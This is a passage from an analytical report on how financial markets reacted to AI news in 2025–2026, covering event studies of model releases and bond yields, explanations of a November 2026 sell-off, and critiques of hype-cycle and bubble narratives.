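So at least three-quarters of the day's fall came after the first explanations. Either something else happened or the selling prompted more selling. Two pieces of news that don't appear in the early Dow Jones story may have contributed. Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, was investigating Nvidia's accounting, and President Trump threatened a tax on companies that build data centers abroad. Minute-by-minute prices would show whether the market dropped when each piece of news came out. Without them, both remain only possible explanations.

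Others attributed the fall to fear or sentiment. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a strategist at the French bank who used that phrase, and Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade, who called the fall "highly sentiment driven", given how strong the economy and company profits were. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies told Dow Jones that investors feared a peak in AI spending without any compelling evidence of one. These are attributions too, and "panic" is especially easy to apply afterwards because it can describe any fall the speaker considers too large. Wood's explanation is more useful because it can be tested. In his version, investors were afraid that Nvidia would stop financing the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. If that is right, Nvidia's next accounts and the cloud companies' borrowing costs should show it.

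There was some evidence of strain in credit. SpaceX had to offer a yield of 8.3% to sell $32 billion of bonds, which Lango took as a sign that money was running out for weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave. Higher borrowing costs would directly threaten the data center plans of indebted companies, but they would also lower the value of all distant profits, so the high yield could support an explanation based on either AI or interest rates.

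CBS News promised six reasons for the falling market in its headline. Listing several causes is more honest than naming one, but it makes the explanation much harder to refute.

The market recovered faster than most of these explanations would suggest. Xinhua's closing figures put the S&P 500 at 7,324 on November 18, the day before Anthropic's debut, and at 7,406 on December 3. The Nasdaq rose from 24,430 to 24,773 over the same period. Both indexes regained their losses from November 19 and 20 within eight trading days, despite two more bad days. Choe's *Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks tumble, dragging down US market* (2026) reported the first, on November 24, and Scripps News' *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps* (2026) covered the second, on November 25, when new figures showed high inflation.

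The rebound is weaker evidence that the crash was a panic than it looks. On November 20 the VIX, an index of the swings that option prices imply for the S&P 500 over the next month, rose above 30. That corresponds to typical moves of about 1.9% over a day, or 5.3% over eight days. The rebound from the low was 7%, which would not be rare in such a volatile market even if the fall on November 20 had been entirely justified and later news, such as Huang having his job back by December 4, turned out better.

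Huang's return provides a fairer test of the story about his departure than the November fall does, because the story was told before anyone could see how the stock would move when he came back. If losing him cost Nvidia's shareholders money, news of his reinstatement should have lifted Nvidia relative to other chip makers. The test isn't clean, because he returned to face a Senate hearing.

In November, the supposed cause came before the drop on some single days but not before the decline as a whole, since AI shares had been falling for six weeks before Anthropic's debut. Doubts about AI spending probably contributed on November 20, when chip makers fell much more than other stocks. The evidence for November 19 points away from AI. No single cause comes close to fully explaining either day.

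David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management considered technology shares "overdue" for a correction, a description without a date, so a fall in any month would fit. Larkin said that only five of the last 15 corrections since 1983 had turned into bear markets, meaning falls of at least 20%. That implies a one-in-three chance, which is easier to check later.

### December 4: two explanations for falling bond yields

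On December 4 news outlets also disagreed about the bond market, where the evidence is good enough to choose between their explanations. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.08% to 5.02%. Xinhua attributed this to investors seeking safety from the fall in AI shares, while AP attributed it to the weak jobs report, which made further interest rate rises less urgent.

The two explanations imply different timing for the fall in bond yields. AI shares were falling before the jobs report came out at 8:30 a.m. in New York. The Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI's sales had appeared the previous evening, and by the time trading ended in Asia, hours before the jobs figures, South Korea's main index had lost 5% and Japan's 2.7%. If investors had been moving from AI shares into bonds, yields should have dropped overnight. But AP put the ten-year yield at 5.07% just before the jobs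 report, only a hundredth of a point below Thursday's close, so almost all of its fall to 5.01% by early afternoon came after the figures.

Other prices also support AP's explanation. Traders cut the number of quarter-point rises they expected in 2027 from three to two. Most American shares were rising that afternoon, including the home builders Lennar and D.R. Horton, which benefit from cheaper mortgages. Frightened investors don't usually buy home builders. AP's explanation accounts for nearly all of the move, though some demand for safety may have helped keep yields down.

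The German news agency dpa-AFX ruled out the jobs report as a driver of the stock market in the headline of *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). This is compatible with AP's account of bonds, but "no driver" may go too far, since the report's effects on share prices through expected profits and through interest rates may have roughly cancelled out. If lower yields were helping technology shares at all, the bad news about AI must have hurt them somewhat more than the closing prices suggest.

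Most of Nvidia's own fall came before the New York market opened. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Fiscal Third-Quarter Filing Will Follow Dec. 4 Deadline* (2026) reported that the shares were down more than 7% before regular trading began and as much as 9% during the day. They closed down 7.8%. Nvidia's confirmation that it would miss the deadline therefore added little to the fall, as one would expect after the news site Semafor had already reported the delay. The early fall points to news known by that morning, which still leaves three possible explanations: the late accounts, OpenAI's sales, and Huang's testimony the day before.

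The order of events is better established here than in any of the earlier cases, mainly because SoftBank's shares reversed direction mid-session. The report on OpenAI probably caused much of the overnight fall in AI shares, but it did not cause the whole day's loss, because Nvidia had news of its own. An investor on Thursday afternoon could not have learned from the public record that both reports were about to appear.

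*Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (Choe, 2026) reports that Friday's losses wiped out the market's gains for the week. At the close, the Nasdaq was still about 12% below its October record and the S&P 500 about 7% below. Nvidia has promised to file its late accounts in the coming weeks. If the delay caused much of the fall in its shares, a clean filing should lift them by several percentage points relative to AMD and Broadcom. If it doesn't, the delay was mostly a convenient explanation for the fall.

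## What controlled studies of AI releases show

Researchers can measure how prices moved around dozens of AI releases, rather than explaining a single sell-off. They use event studies, a method MacKinlay demonstrated on profit announcements.

### From one release to thirty

Researchers first need a list of dates, chosen by a rule that ignores how prices moved. DeepSeek released its R1 model a week before Nvidia's crash of January 27, 2025. Anyone who chooses January 27 because prices fell that day is certain to find a large reaction. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) lists both dates in its calendar of releases but measures returns from the release date.

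For shares, the next step is to compute abnormal returns. Borri and colleagues estimated normal returns from the period between 250 and 30 trading days before each release, which keeps most rumors about the new model out of the estimate. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns (AR) over a window that runs from day a to day b, where day 0 is the release:

cumulative abnormal return = ARₐ + … + AR₀ + … + AR_b

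The researcher then averages these totals over all the releases and repeats the calculation on placebo dates, such as thousands of random sets of trading days. If one in five random sets gives an average at least as large as the real one, the real average is weak evidence of an effect.

A study needs many AI releases to detect a modest effect on bond yields. Suppose each release lowers the yield on ten-year US government bonds by 0.10 percentage points between 15 trading days before and 15 days after, and unrelated news typically moves the yield by 0.06 points a day. Over 30 daily changes, the unrelated moves typically add up to about 0.06 × √30 = 0.33 points, three times the effect. The yield would fall in about 62% of cases, compared with 50% if releases had no effect, so we can learn almost nothing from one release. Averaging 30 separate releases reduces the error to 0.33/√30 = 0.06 points,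 which makes the effect 1.7 times the error. About 43 releases would make the effect twice the error, the usual standard for calling a result significant.

This assumes that the windows don't overlap, but AI companies release models too often for that. Only about eight separate windows of 31 trading days fit in a year, and the main study of bond yields includes 16 release dates in 2025.

### Bond yields around model releases

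*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI with a large and lasting impact on living standards, including through the risk of human extinction. The paper studies government bonds because their payments don't depend on the profits of OpenAI or Nvidia, so a change in their yields is more likely to reflect what investors expect for the economy as a whole.

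The September 2025 version covered 15 major releases in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi stopped at the end of 2024 because the 2025 tariff announcements would have added a lot of other news. For most maturities, the median yield fell by more than 0.10 percentage points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it. Yields on inflation-protected and corporate bonds also fell.

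In their July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi extended the period to cover November 2022 to December 2025. They limited the main sample to the four labs that ranked most consistently near the top of the Arena leaderboard, which excluded DeepSeek and left 30 dates. Yields again fell, by more than 0.10 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Some release windows overlap, so the regression assigns each day to every release near it. Claude Opus 4.1 came out on August 5, 2025, and GPT-5 two days later, so August 8 was day 3 for one and day 1 for the other. The regression treats that day's change in yield as the sum of a typical day-3 effect and a typical day-1 effect, plus noise. Adding up the daily effects gives the total change over the window. The method assumes that the effects of two releases add up and that every release has the same effect,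 which can't be quite true.

Andrews and Farboodi tested the result in two main ways. First, they drew 5,000 random sets of dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real list. Second, they kept the real dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction, which preserves any clustering of the releases. The shift test needs data from long after each release, so they dropped releases after July 7, 2025.

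They also sorted the releases by whether each brought good news about the speed of AI progress, using the forecasting site Metaculus, where users predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases ("faster") and later around 13 ("slower"). The table gives p-values corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields.

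| Releases | Window in trading days | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 either side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 either side | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 15 either side | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 "faster" | 30 either side | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 15 either side | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 "slower" | 30 either side | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all 30 releases together is moderate and depends on the window. It is stronger for the "faster" releases, but a significant result for only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when the second group is smaller. A more direct test compares the releases' ranking by how far the forecast date moved with their ranking by yield change. For 20-year bonds, the correlation between the rankings was 0.59 in the shorter window, far more than chance would usually produce, and 0.17 in the longer window,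 which is indistinguishable from zero.

The labels also depend on what forecasters did up to 15 trading days after the release. An investor could not have known on the day whether a release would count as "faster", so the result is not useful for trading. Other AI news in those weeks could also have moved both the forecasts and the yields.

Oddly, yields didn't rise around the "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi think these releases were not really bad news. Metaculus users' estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around "slower" releases and 1.3 points around "faster" ones. Most of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, after which the estimate was above 95% and had little room to rise.

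The timing is harder to explain. Yields started to fall two to three weeks (10 to 15 trading days) before a release. Some testers do see models early. The evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But a handful of testers would have to influence one of the largest markets in the world, and seven days covers only part of the gap. Rumors about a model's quality may circulate earlier, or something else may have been lowering yields.

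Andrews and Farboodi looked for such a cause. The result for "faster" releases held at longer maturities when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It also held when they drew the placebo dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, government bond auctions or technology conferences. Dropping any single release made little difference, including GPT-4, which came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. When they dropped two or three releases, yields still fell, but for some combinations the fall was no longer significant. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they can't rule one out with 30 dates in three years.

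### What the falling yields might mean

Standard theory gives the inflation-adjusted interest rate as roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ − u

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth they expect in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. δ is the yearly chance of an event after which savings no longer matter, and u rises with uncertainty about growth. People who expect to be much richer see less need to save, so interest rates have to rise to attract lenders. People who expect extinction ("doom") or limitless abundance ("bliss") also see less need to save. Bond prices can't distinguish doom from bliss, because savings are useless in both.

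Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had used this theory to argue that real interest rates would be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. A release that made such AI look closer should therefore raise yields, but yields fell after the releases. Under the theory, this means investors expected lower growth, thought doom or bliss less likely, or became more uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi largely dismiss greater uncertainty as the explanation, because its effect should grow with a bond's maturity and they found about the same shift at all long maturities. If γ is 2, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points.

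These figures seem small, but over all 30 releases they add up to 1.47 points of annual growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. If falling odds of extreme outcomes explain everything, investors in 2022 must have put the chance of doom or bliss at 2.93% a year or more, since a probability can't fall below zero. That is about 59% over 30 years, which very few bond investors can have believed. The ten-year yield was also higher at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT came out, so if releases did push yields down, other news pushed them up by more. Andrews and Farboodi concede that the model's assumptions are implausible and discuss several alternatives.

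*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, argues that yields should fall on good news about growth. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than government spending, so the government's debt becomes safer. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.70 points. Around 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. By that estimate, investors would have had to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.01 points per release, which is far more plausible than the figures from the standard model.

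If their explanation is right and US debt became safer, the price of insurance against an American default should also have dropped. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year insurance mostly moved as it did around random dates. That counts against the explanation, though the market for this insurance is small and may be a poor guide.

Others point to demand for safe assets. AI might make wealthy people richer, and they would save much of the gain in bonds, or workers who fear for their jobs might save more. Either could explain the fall without assuming that investors expect slower growth overall. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from PIMCO, one of the largest bond investors, combines extra saving with better public finances and concludes that AI may be good for bonds in the medium term.

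All these explanations came after the result. Andrews had thought the data might show rising growth expectations, if they showed anything, and called the fall in yields "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. Farboodi suggested that AI might displace workers or mainly benefit its investors, but said they had no specific evidence for either explanation. The event study therefore gives fairly good evidence that yields fell, but much weaker evidence of why.

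The MIT Sloan summary also gets the direction of bond prices wrong. It correctly reports that yields declined, but then describes this as a fall in bond prices, which move in the opposite direction to yields. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs 100/1.0425¹⁰ = $65.95 at a yield of 4.25%, and $66.59 at 4.15%. A 0.10-point fall in yields therefore raised the price by about 1%. A reader of the summary might think that investors were selling off government bonds around AI releases, when they were bidding the prices up.

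Marginal Revolution's blog post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* answered its title's question with "No" and then quoted the abstract of Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 paper. If the standard model is right, that is a reasonable reading of which way investors' beliefs moved. But investors can lower the odds they give an extreme outcome only if those odds were above zero to begin with, and Andrews and Farboodi concluded in the same paper that investors do take transformative AI seriously.

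The abstract of the 2026 version now includes that conclusion, in the more cautious form that investors "may" do so. The conclusion is based on yields having moved at all, so a rise would have supported it equally well. Only a finding that yields didn't react would have counted against it.

### Adding open models

The result also depends on which labs are included. The four labs in the 2026 version mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also includes models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others that anyone can download. It covers 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to August 2025.

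The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open releases. There is much stronger statistical evidence for the gap between the two than for the rise around open releases. The effect was roughly zero when Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, but a study of only the leading American labs would have found a large one.

Björkegren suggests that investors may think open models spread the gains from AI more widely, or that they lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects. Open models also tend to be weaker than closed ones and more often come from China, but he found no meaningful difference in yields when he split the releases by performance or, among open models, by country.

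He also found none when he split them by the Metaculus forecasts, which seems to contradict the 2026 paper. The difference may come from the samples, since a mixed sample would hide both effects if good news about closed models lowers yields and good news about open ones raises them. Björkegren's estimates point slightly in that direction but are extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi still found that yields fell around "faster" releases after they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, though the result was less statistically significant.

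### Shares around AI releases

Shares are noisier than bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved around releases as they did around random dates, but the test could easily have missed an effect on Nvidia. If its shares typically move 3% a day, unrelated news would move them by about 23% over 60 daily changes. Averaging over 30 separate releases still leaves an error of about 4%, so an effect would have to be around 8% to stand out. Björkegren also tested share prices, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

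Comparing two groups of shares removes much of this noise, because news that moves the whole market affects both. Borri and colleagues measured each company's exposure to AI by how closely its shares had followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks. Their usage data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models. They compared the most exposed fifth of shares with the least exposed fifth.

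| Releases | Raw gap, day 0 to day 5 | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 29 from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 1.73 points | 0.93 points |
| 36 from other developers | 0.98 points | 0.25 points |

The adjustment removes the market's effect and also the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, which matters because the most exposed shares had already done better over the previous year. After Borri and colleagues made the adjustment, the gap around the 29 leading releases was only borderline significant. The leading releases seem to have had a larger effect than the others, but the difference of 0.68 points has a standard error of about 0.6, so it could easily be chance.

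Here too, the gap began to widen before the release. It reached about 3.5 points from five days before to ten days after, but only about half of that came between the release day and five days later. Exposed shares also did better by 0.34 points a week in weeks without a leading release, so release news can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of window also matters. For DeepSeek's R1, the six-day window ran from January 21, the first trading day after the release, to January 28, so it included both Nvidia's crash and the rebound. A two-day window would have missed both.

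*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could do, based on its employees' tasks. The study then constructed a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in the companies with the most exposed workforces and sold short those with the least exposed. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, this portfolio gained about 0.4% a day. The revised version of the paper puts the total gain at 5%. The effect was stronger for companies with more data of their own, which fits the idea that they could make better use of the technology.

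The study covers many companies but only one event. Companies with similar workforces tend to rise and fall together, so a thousand of them don't provide a thousand independent tests. ChatGPT was also released on the day that the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, signaled smaller interest rate rises and the Nasdaq gained 4.4%. If companies with many office workers are more sensitive to interest rates, some of the portfolio's gain may be due to Powell's announcement. The link with data is harder to explain by interest rates.

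Later evidence suggests that the early gains did not simply reflect bets on companies that would benefit from AI. Eisfeldt and Schubert (2024) reported in *AI and Finance* that ChatGPT had affected companies in all industries, with widely varying impact. A company can save on wages when AI does its employees' work but lose customers who can use AI for the same work, as investors in legal publishers seem to have feared in February 2026. Eisfeldt and colleagues treat the exposure of a company's workforce separately from that of its products.

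The definition of "exposed to AI" also varies between studies. Borri and colleagues worked out which occupations their own measure favored, and the result was almost unrelated to the task-based measure from the ChatGPT study. Their ranking of S&P 500 companies put the advertising software company AppLovin first and the chip maker AMD among the lowest.

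## The hype cycle and the bubble as explanations

Event studies of AI releases measure reactions over days or weeks, while two popular narratives, the hype cycle and the bubble, are meant to explain AI-linked share prices over years. In the hype cycle, expectations of a new technology climb too high, collapse and then recover to a level below the peak. A bubble means, roughly, that prices have risen beyond what future profits justify and will fall. Either can sound like an explanation once prices have dropped, but neither explains anything unless it rules out some outcome in advance.

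### Gartner's curve

The research and advisory company Gartner has published hype cycles since 1995, when its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first one. Gartner divides the cycle into five phases. The first, the Innovation Trigger, is a breakthrough or product launch that gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, use is growing but there is still more hype than proof. In the Trough of Disillusionment, early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the Slope of Enlightenment, companies work out what the technology is good for, and on the Plateau of Productivity it becomes mainstream.

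The hype cycle's horizontal axis is time, but it has no dates. Gartner labeled the vertical axis "visibility" at first and later "expectations", and never gave it units. Its analysts place each technology on the curve by judgment. They also estimate how many years it will take to reach the plateau, which is the easiest part of the chart to check against what later happened.

Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in 2023, according to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*. In 2024 it placed the technology just past the peak. By 2025 generative AI was in the trough, and BigDATAwire (2025) reported Gartner's finding that only 43% of organizations considered their data ready for AI. Gartner estimated that year that generative AI would reach the plateau in about two to five years, according to Jikguard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's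 2025 Hype Cycle report*. In the public summary of its 2026 chart, Gartner (2026) gave generative AI no position and reported that concerns had shifted from what the models can do to reliability and return on investment.

This sequence does not match the timing of share prices. Nvidia's shares did not peak until October 6, 2026, more than a year after Gartner had put generative AI in the trough. Between those dates, Nvidia reported quarterly sales of $68 billion, up 73% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *A Shoe Company Rebranded as an AI Firm and the Stock Jumped* (2026). Gartner could fairly reply that the curve describes the mood of corporate customers, not investors, but then a fall in AI shares is no evidence for the curve.

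### Do technologies follow it?

In 2010, Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer objected to how Gartner derives the curve's shape. Gartner adds a hump of excitement to a slower S-shaped rise in the technology's maturity, but the two have no common unit and so can't be added. Steinert and Leifer also followed technologies through Gartner's annual charts and found that many did not move along the curve as the model predicts.

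AI agents show why the missing unit matters. Gartner put them at the peak in 2025, and in 2026 it found that 17% of organizations had deployed them. Gartner's older guides start the plateau when roughly 20% of a technology's intended users have adopted it. Measured by adoption, then, AI agents were almost at the plateau a year after Gartner put them at the peak.

In 2016, Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and again found inconsistencies. They suggested keeping the idea that expectations can overshoot and recover, but not necessarily the curve. The same year, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016. More than 200 technologies had appeared on them, about 50 for only one year. He counted only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved along the curve somewhat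 predictably.

The Economist made a newer count in 2024, tracing breakthrough technologies over time. Perhaps a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Others became common without any slump, and about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out. These figures depend on which technologies are included and how much disappointment counts as a trough. Even so, a technology in the trough seems more likely to stay there than to recover, while Gartner's drawing shows only the recovery.

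### Why the curve fits any outcome

Gartner does not specify which dates belong to each phase of the curve, or how many dollars or news articles correspond to each height. Anyone comparing a share price or a count of articles with the curve must choose both, and so can stretch both axes. The curve specifies only that a rise is followed by a fall and then a smaller rise.

Nearly every price history contains a rise, a later fall and a still later rise. If a coin toss decided whether a share rose or fell each day, there would be 1,048,576 possible sequences over 20 days, and all but 211 of them (99.98%) would contain that pattern. Someone drawing a hype cycle curve can pick the days that fit it and ignore the rest.

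The hype cycle also fits whatever happens next. If AI shares rise next year, they had not reached the peak, or they are on the slope. If they fall, they are in the trough, and if they stay flat, they are on the plateau. If the technology disappears, Gartner has a category for technologies that become obsolete before they reach the plateau. By Bayes' rule, none of these outcomes can raise anyone's confidence in the curve, because it would have fitted the others just as well.

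Gartner does make some forecasts that could turn out false and that don't depend on the curve's shape. One is that generative AI will reach the plateau between about 2027 and 2030, though testing this requires an agreed measure of the plateau. Another is that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027.

### What people mean by a bubble

The economist Eugene Fama, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on asset prices, defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline." By this definition, if investors overpaid for AI shares but nobody could have known it at the time, there was no bubble.

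Theorists often use a narrower definition. They split the logarithm of a price into a part that reflects expected dividends and discount rates, and a part that exists only because buyers expect to resell at a higher price:

p = f + b

Rational investors will hold the bubble part b only if they expect it to keep growing, by about 3% a year in the American market. Statisticians therefore look for prices that rise at an accelerating pace, most often with the PSY test, named after its inventors, Phillips, Shi and Yu.

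A new technology can set off this test without any bubble. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which a technology temporarily raised dividend growth and prices contained no speculation. The PSY test found a bubble in 93% to 100% of the samples, depending on the version, instead of the intended 5%. The paper then used productivity, investment in information technology and patents to estimate how much of the real Nasdaq's rise technology could explain, and tested only the remainder. The test still found a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000, but none in the AI rally of 2020–2025.

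The second result is weaker because a boom in share prices can itself increase investment and patents, so subtracting them may remove part of a bubble. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as robust and a negative one as a limit on how large the bubble could be. The estimated link between technology and prices was also unstable in both periods, and Tesla and Apple still showed some signs of a bubble.

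### A rise and fall without irrational investors

Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that prices can soar and collapse even if every investor is rational. In their model, nobody knows how much a new technology will raise productivity. Companies try it on a small scale, and investors learn from the results. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts it and can't go back.

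Good news then affects the price by raising expected profits and by making adoption by the whole economy more likely. While the technology is small, its failure would barely hurt an investor with many kinds of shares. Once the whole economy is about to depend on it, a disappointment would hit all of the investor's wealth at once, so the investor demands a higher return.

The $100 share from the earlier examples has a $4 dividend, 4% expected growth and an 8% discount rate. Early good news raises expected growth to 5%, and the price rises to $133. Further good news raises expected growth to 5.5%, but adoption now looks likely, so the discount rate rises to 9.5%. The price falls back to $100, although all the news was good.

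A selection effect makes the pattern look more regular than it is. Historians write about railroads and the internet because the economy adopted them, and in those cases good news kept coming and risk kept growing. Investors at the time could not know which technologies would succeed. In the model, they never expect prices to fall, and they earn a fair return on average. Pástor and Veronesi therefore say that such bubbles can be observed afterwards but not predicted beforehand.

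That would make the theory as easy to fit to any outcome as the hype cycle if it covered only prices. But it also implies that technology shares' β, their sensitivity to the market, rises sharply before the revolution ends. The Nasdaq's β doubled between 1997 and 2002, and its volatility tripled. Railroad shares behaved similarly in the 1850s. The match is less impressive because Pástor and Veronesi already had the price records when they chose the end dates, 2002 and about 1857.

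Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the crash depends on a simplification. In the basic version, the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. When companies can adopt at any time, prices rise steadily and never crash under the standard settings. Their approximation shows why:

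log price = w × log(price if never adopted) + (1 − w) × log(price if adopted now)

Here w is the fraction of the remaining period that investors expect to pass before adoption. Suppose that 20 years remain, that the stock is worth $200 without adoption and $100 with immediate adoption, and that investors expect adoption in 10 years. Then w is 0.5 and the price is $141. Suppose good news then raises both values by 10%. If it also cuts the expected wait to two years, the price drops to $118. If it cuts the wait only to nine and a half years, the price rises to $153. A fixed deadline can produce the sudden drop from ten years to two. Without a deadline, companies' plans change gradually, and higher expected profits outweigh the added risk.

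Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the theory's distinctive sign, which is prices falling while profits still improve. They did not find it in the dot-com crash, when technology companies' profitability fell along with their shares, or in AI shares up to December 2025, when prices and profitability were rising together. In November 2026 Nvidia's shares kept falling after strong results, but one company in a leadership crisis is poor evidence for a theory about the whole economy.

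### How often run-ups end in a crash

If Fama and Pástor and Veronesi are right, a large rise should not predict low returns. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested this on American industries from 1926 to 2014. It found 40 run-ups in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40, the industry then crashed, which the paper defined as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

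| Two-year rise, both in total and beyond the market | Run-ups | Followed by a crash | Followed by a further boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% |

A boom here means a return over the following two years at least 40 percentage points above that of safe government bills. Across all industries and months, the chance of a crash within two years was 14%. Among industry sectors outside the United States, the chance of a crash rose from 36% after a 50% run-up to 67% after a 150% run-up.

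Yet Fama was right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the two years, and the other 19 gained 46%, so the average for all 40 was about zero, the same as the market's return. Timing was also hard, because the industries that later crashed rose another 30% on average before peaking about half a year after they qualified as run-ups. Someone who bet against them immediately could have run out of money before prices fell.

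Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether anything besides the price rise distinguished the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Crashes were more common after run-ups with increasing volatility, many new share issues, an accelerating price and especially large gains among young companies. These features also predicted lower returns, which contradicts Fama's view more directly than the crash rates do. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the American data.

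The sample is smaller than it looks because nine of the 21 crashes followed run-ups from 1928–1929 or 1999–2000, and the 80% in the last row is 12 cases out of 15. The rise in the crash rate is convincing because it also appears abroad, but the percentages are not precise odds of a crash in AI shares. An analyst would also have to decide which companies count as the AI industry, and could make that choice after seeing which had fallen.

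### Companies that change their names

Name changes offer a fairly direct test of investor enthusiasm, because a fashionable name alone adds nothing to profits. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that switched to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' abnormal returns added up to about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the gains did not fade. The effect was similar whether or not a company did much business online. Rau and other co-authors later found that companies gained by dropping ".com" from their names after the crash.

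Most of the 95 companies traded outside the main exchanges, where small purchases can move prices a lot. The study is therefore good evidence that some investors paid more for shares because of a label, but weaker evidence that Cisco or Microsoft was overpriced.

The AI version has been milder. Lamont's *Name changes as a bubble symptom* counts 33 AI-themed name changes on major American exchanges from 2023 to April 2026, 17 of them in 2025. As far as Lamont knew, most did not come with large price jumps, and the exceptions came in April 2026. The shoe company Allbirds announced it would become NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582% in a day. Myseum, which had annual revenue of $550, added ".AI" to its name, and its shares rose 129%.

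Allbirds was also selling its shoe business and raising $50 million to enter AI computing, so the announcement contained real news. Even so, Brown (2026) reported that its shares rose from just over $2 to more than $24, then fell below $10 by the end of the month. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* (2026), an automatically generated survey, cites a Financial Times count of at least 27 AI rebrands. The companies' combined value rose by $8.7 billion from before the announcements to its peak, then fell by over half that amount. Measuring from a peak exaggerates the reversal, because the peak is chosen afterwards as the highest point, so a fall always follows it.

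Announcing AI plans had only a marginal effect on larger companies' stock returns, according to Kurter and Bhatti's *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, which examined 138 announcements by 53 companies in Britain's FTSE 100 index from 2019 to 2023.

### The dispute over AI shares

Both sides accept that American shares have been expensive. In *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, Lamont granted that valuations were high and money was pouring in, but argued that companies were not behaving as they do in bubbles. Executives know their businesses well and sell new shares when the shares are overpriced. According to Fortune (2026), American companies had instead bought back about $1 trillion of their own shares in a year.

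Nvidia's 73% sales growth, which defenders of the boom also cite, shows that cloud companies are buying chips, but not that the chips pay for themselves. In the run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues studied, fast sales growth did not make a crash less likely.

The case for a bubble rests mainly on spending. Alphabet planned capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, and Amazon about $200 billion. If all of this were AI equipment that lasts five years, the two companies would need about $100 billion of extra cash a year to earn 10% on it. The true figure is lower because some of the money goes to warehouses and to buildings that last much longer than five years. The economics newsletter econjared argued in mid-2026 that AI spending and valuations had moved further ahead of AI profits.

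Some of the profits that make valuations look reasonable also depend on AI valuations. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia own stakes in AI developers and count increases in the value of these stakes as income. According to an analysis cited by DSHR's Blog (2026), American companies' profit growth in early 2026 would have been close to its five-year average of 16% without these gains. If OpenAI had to raise money at a lower valuation, its shareholders would have to report losses.

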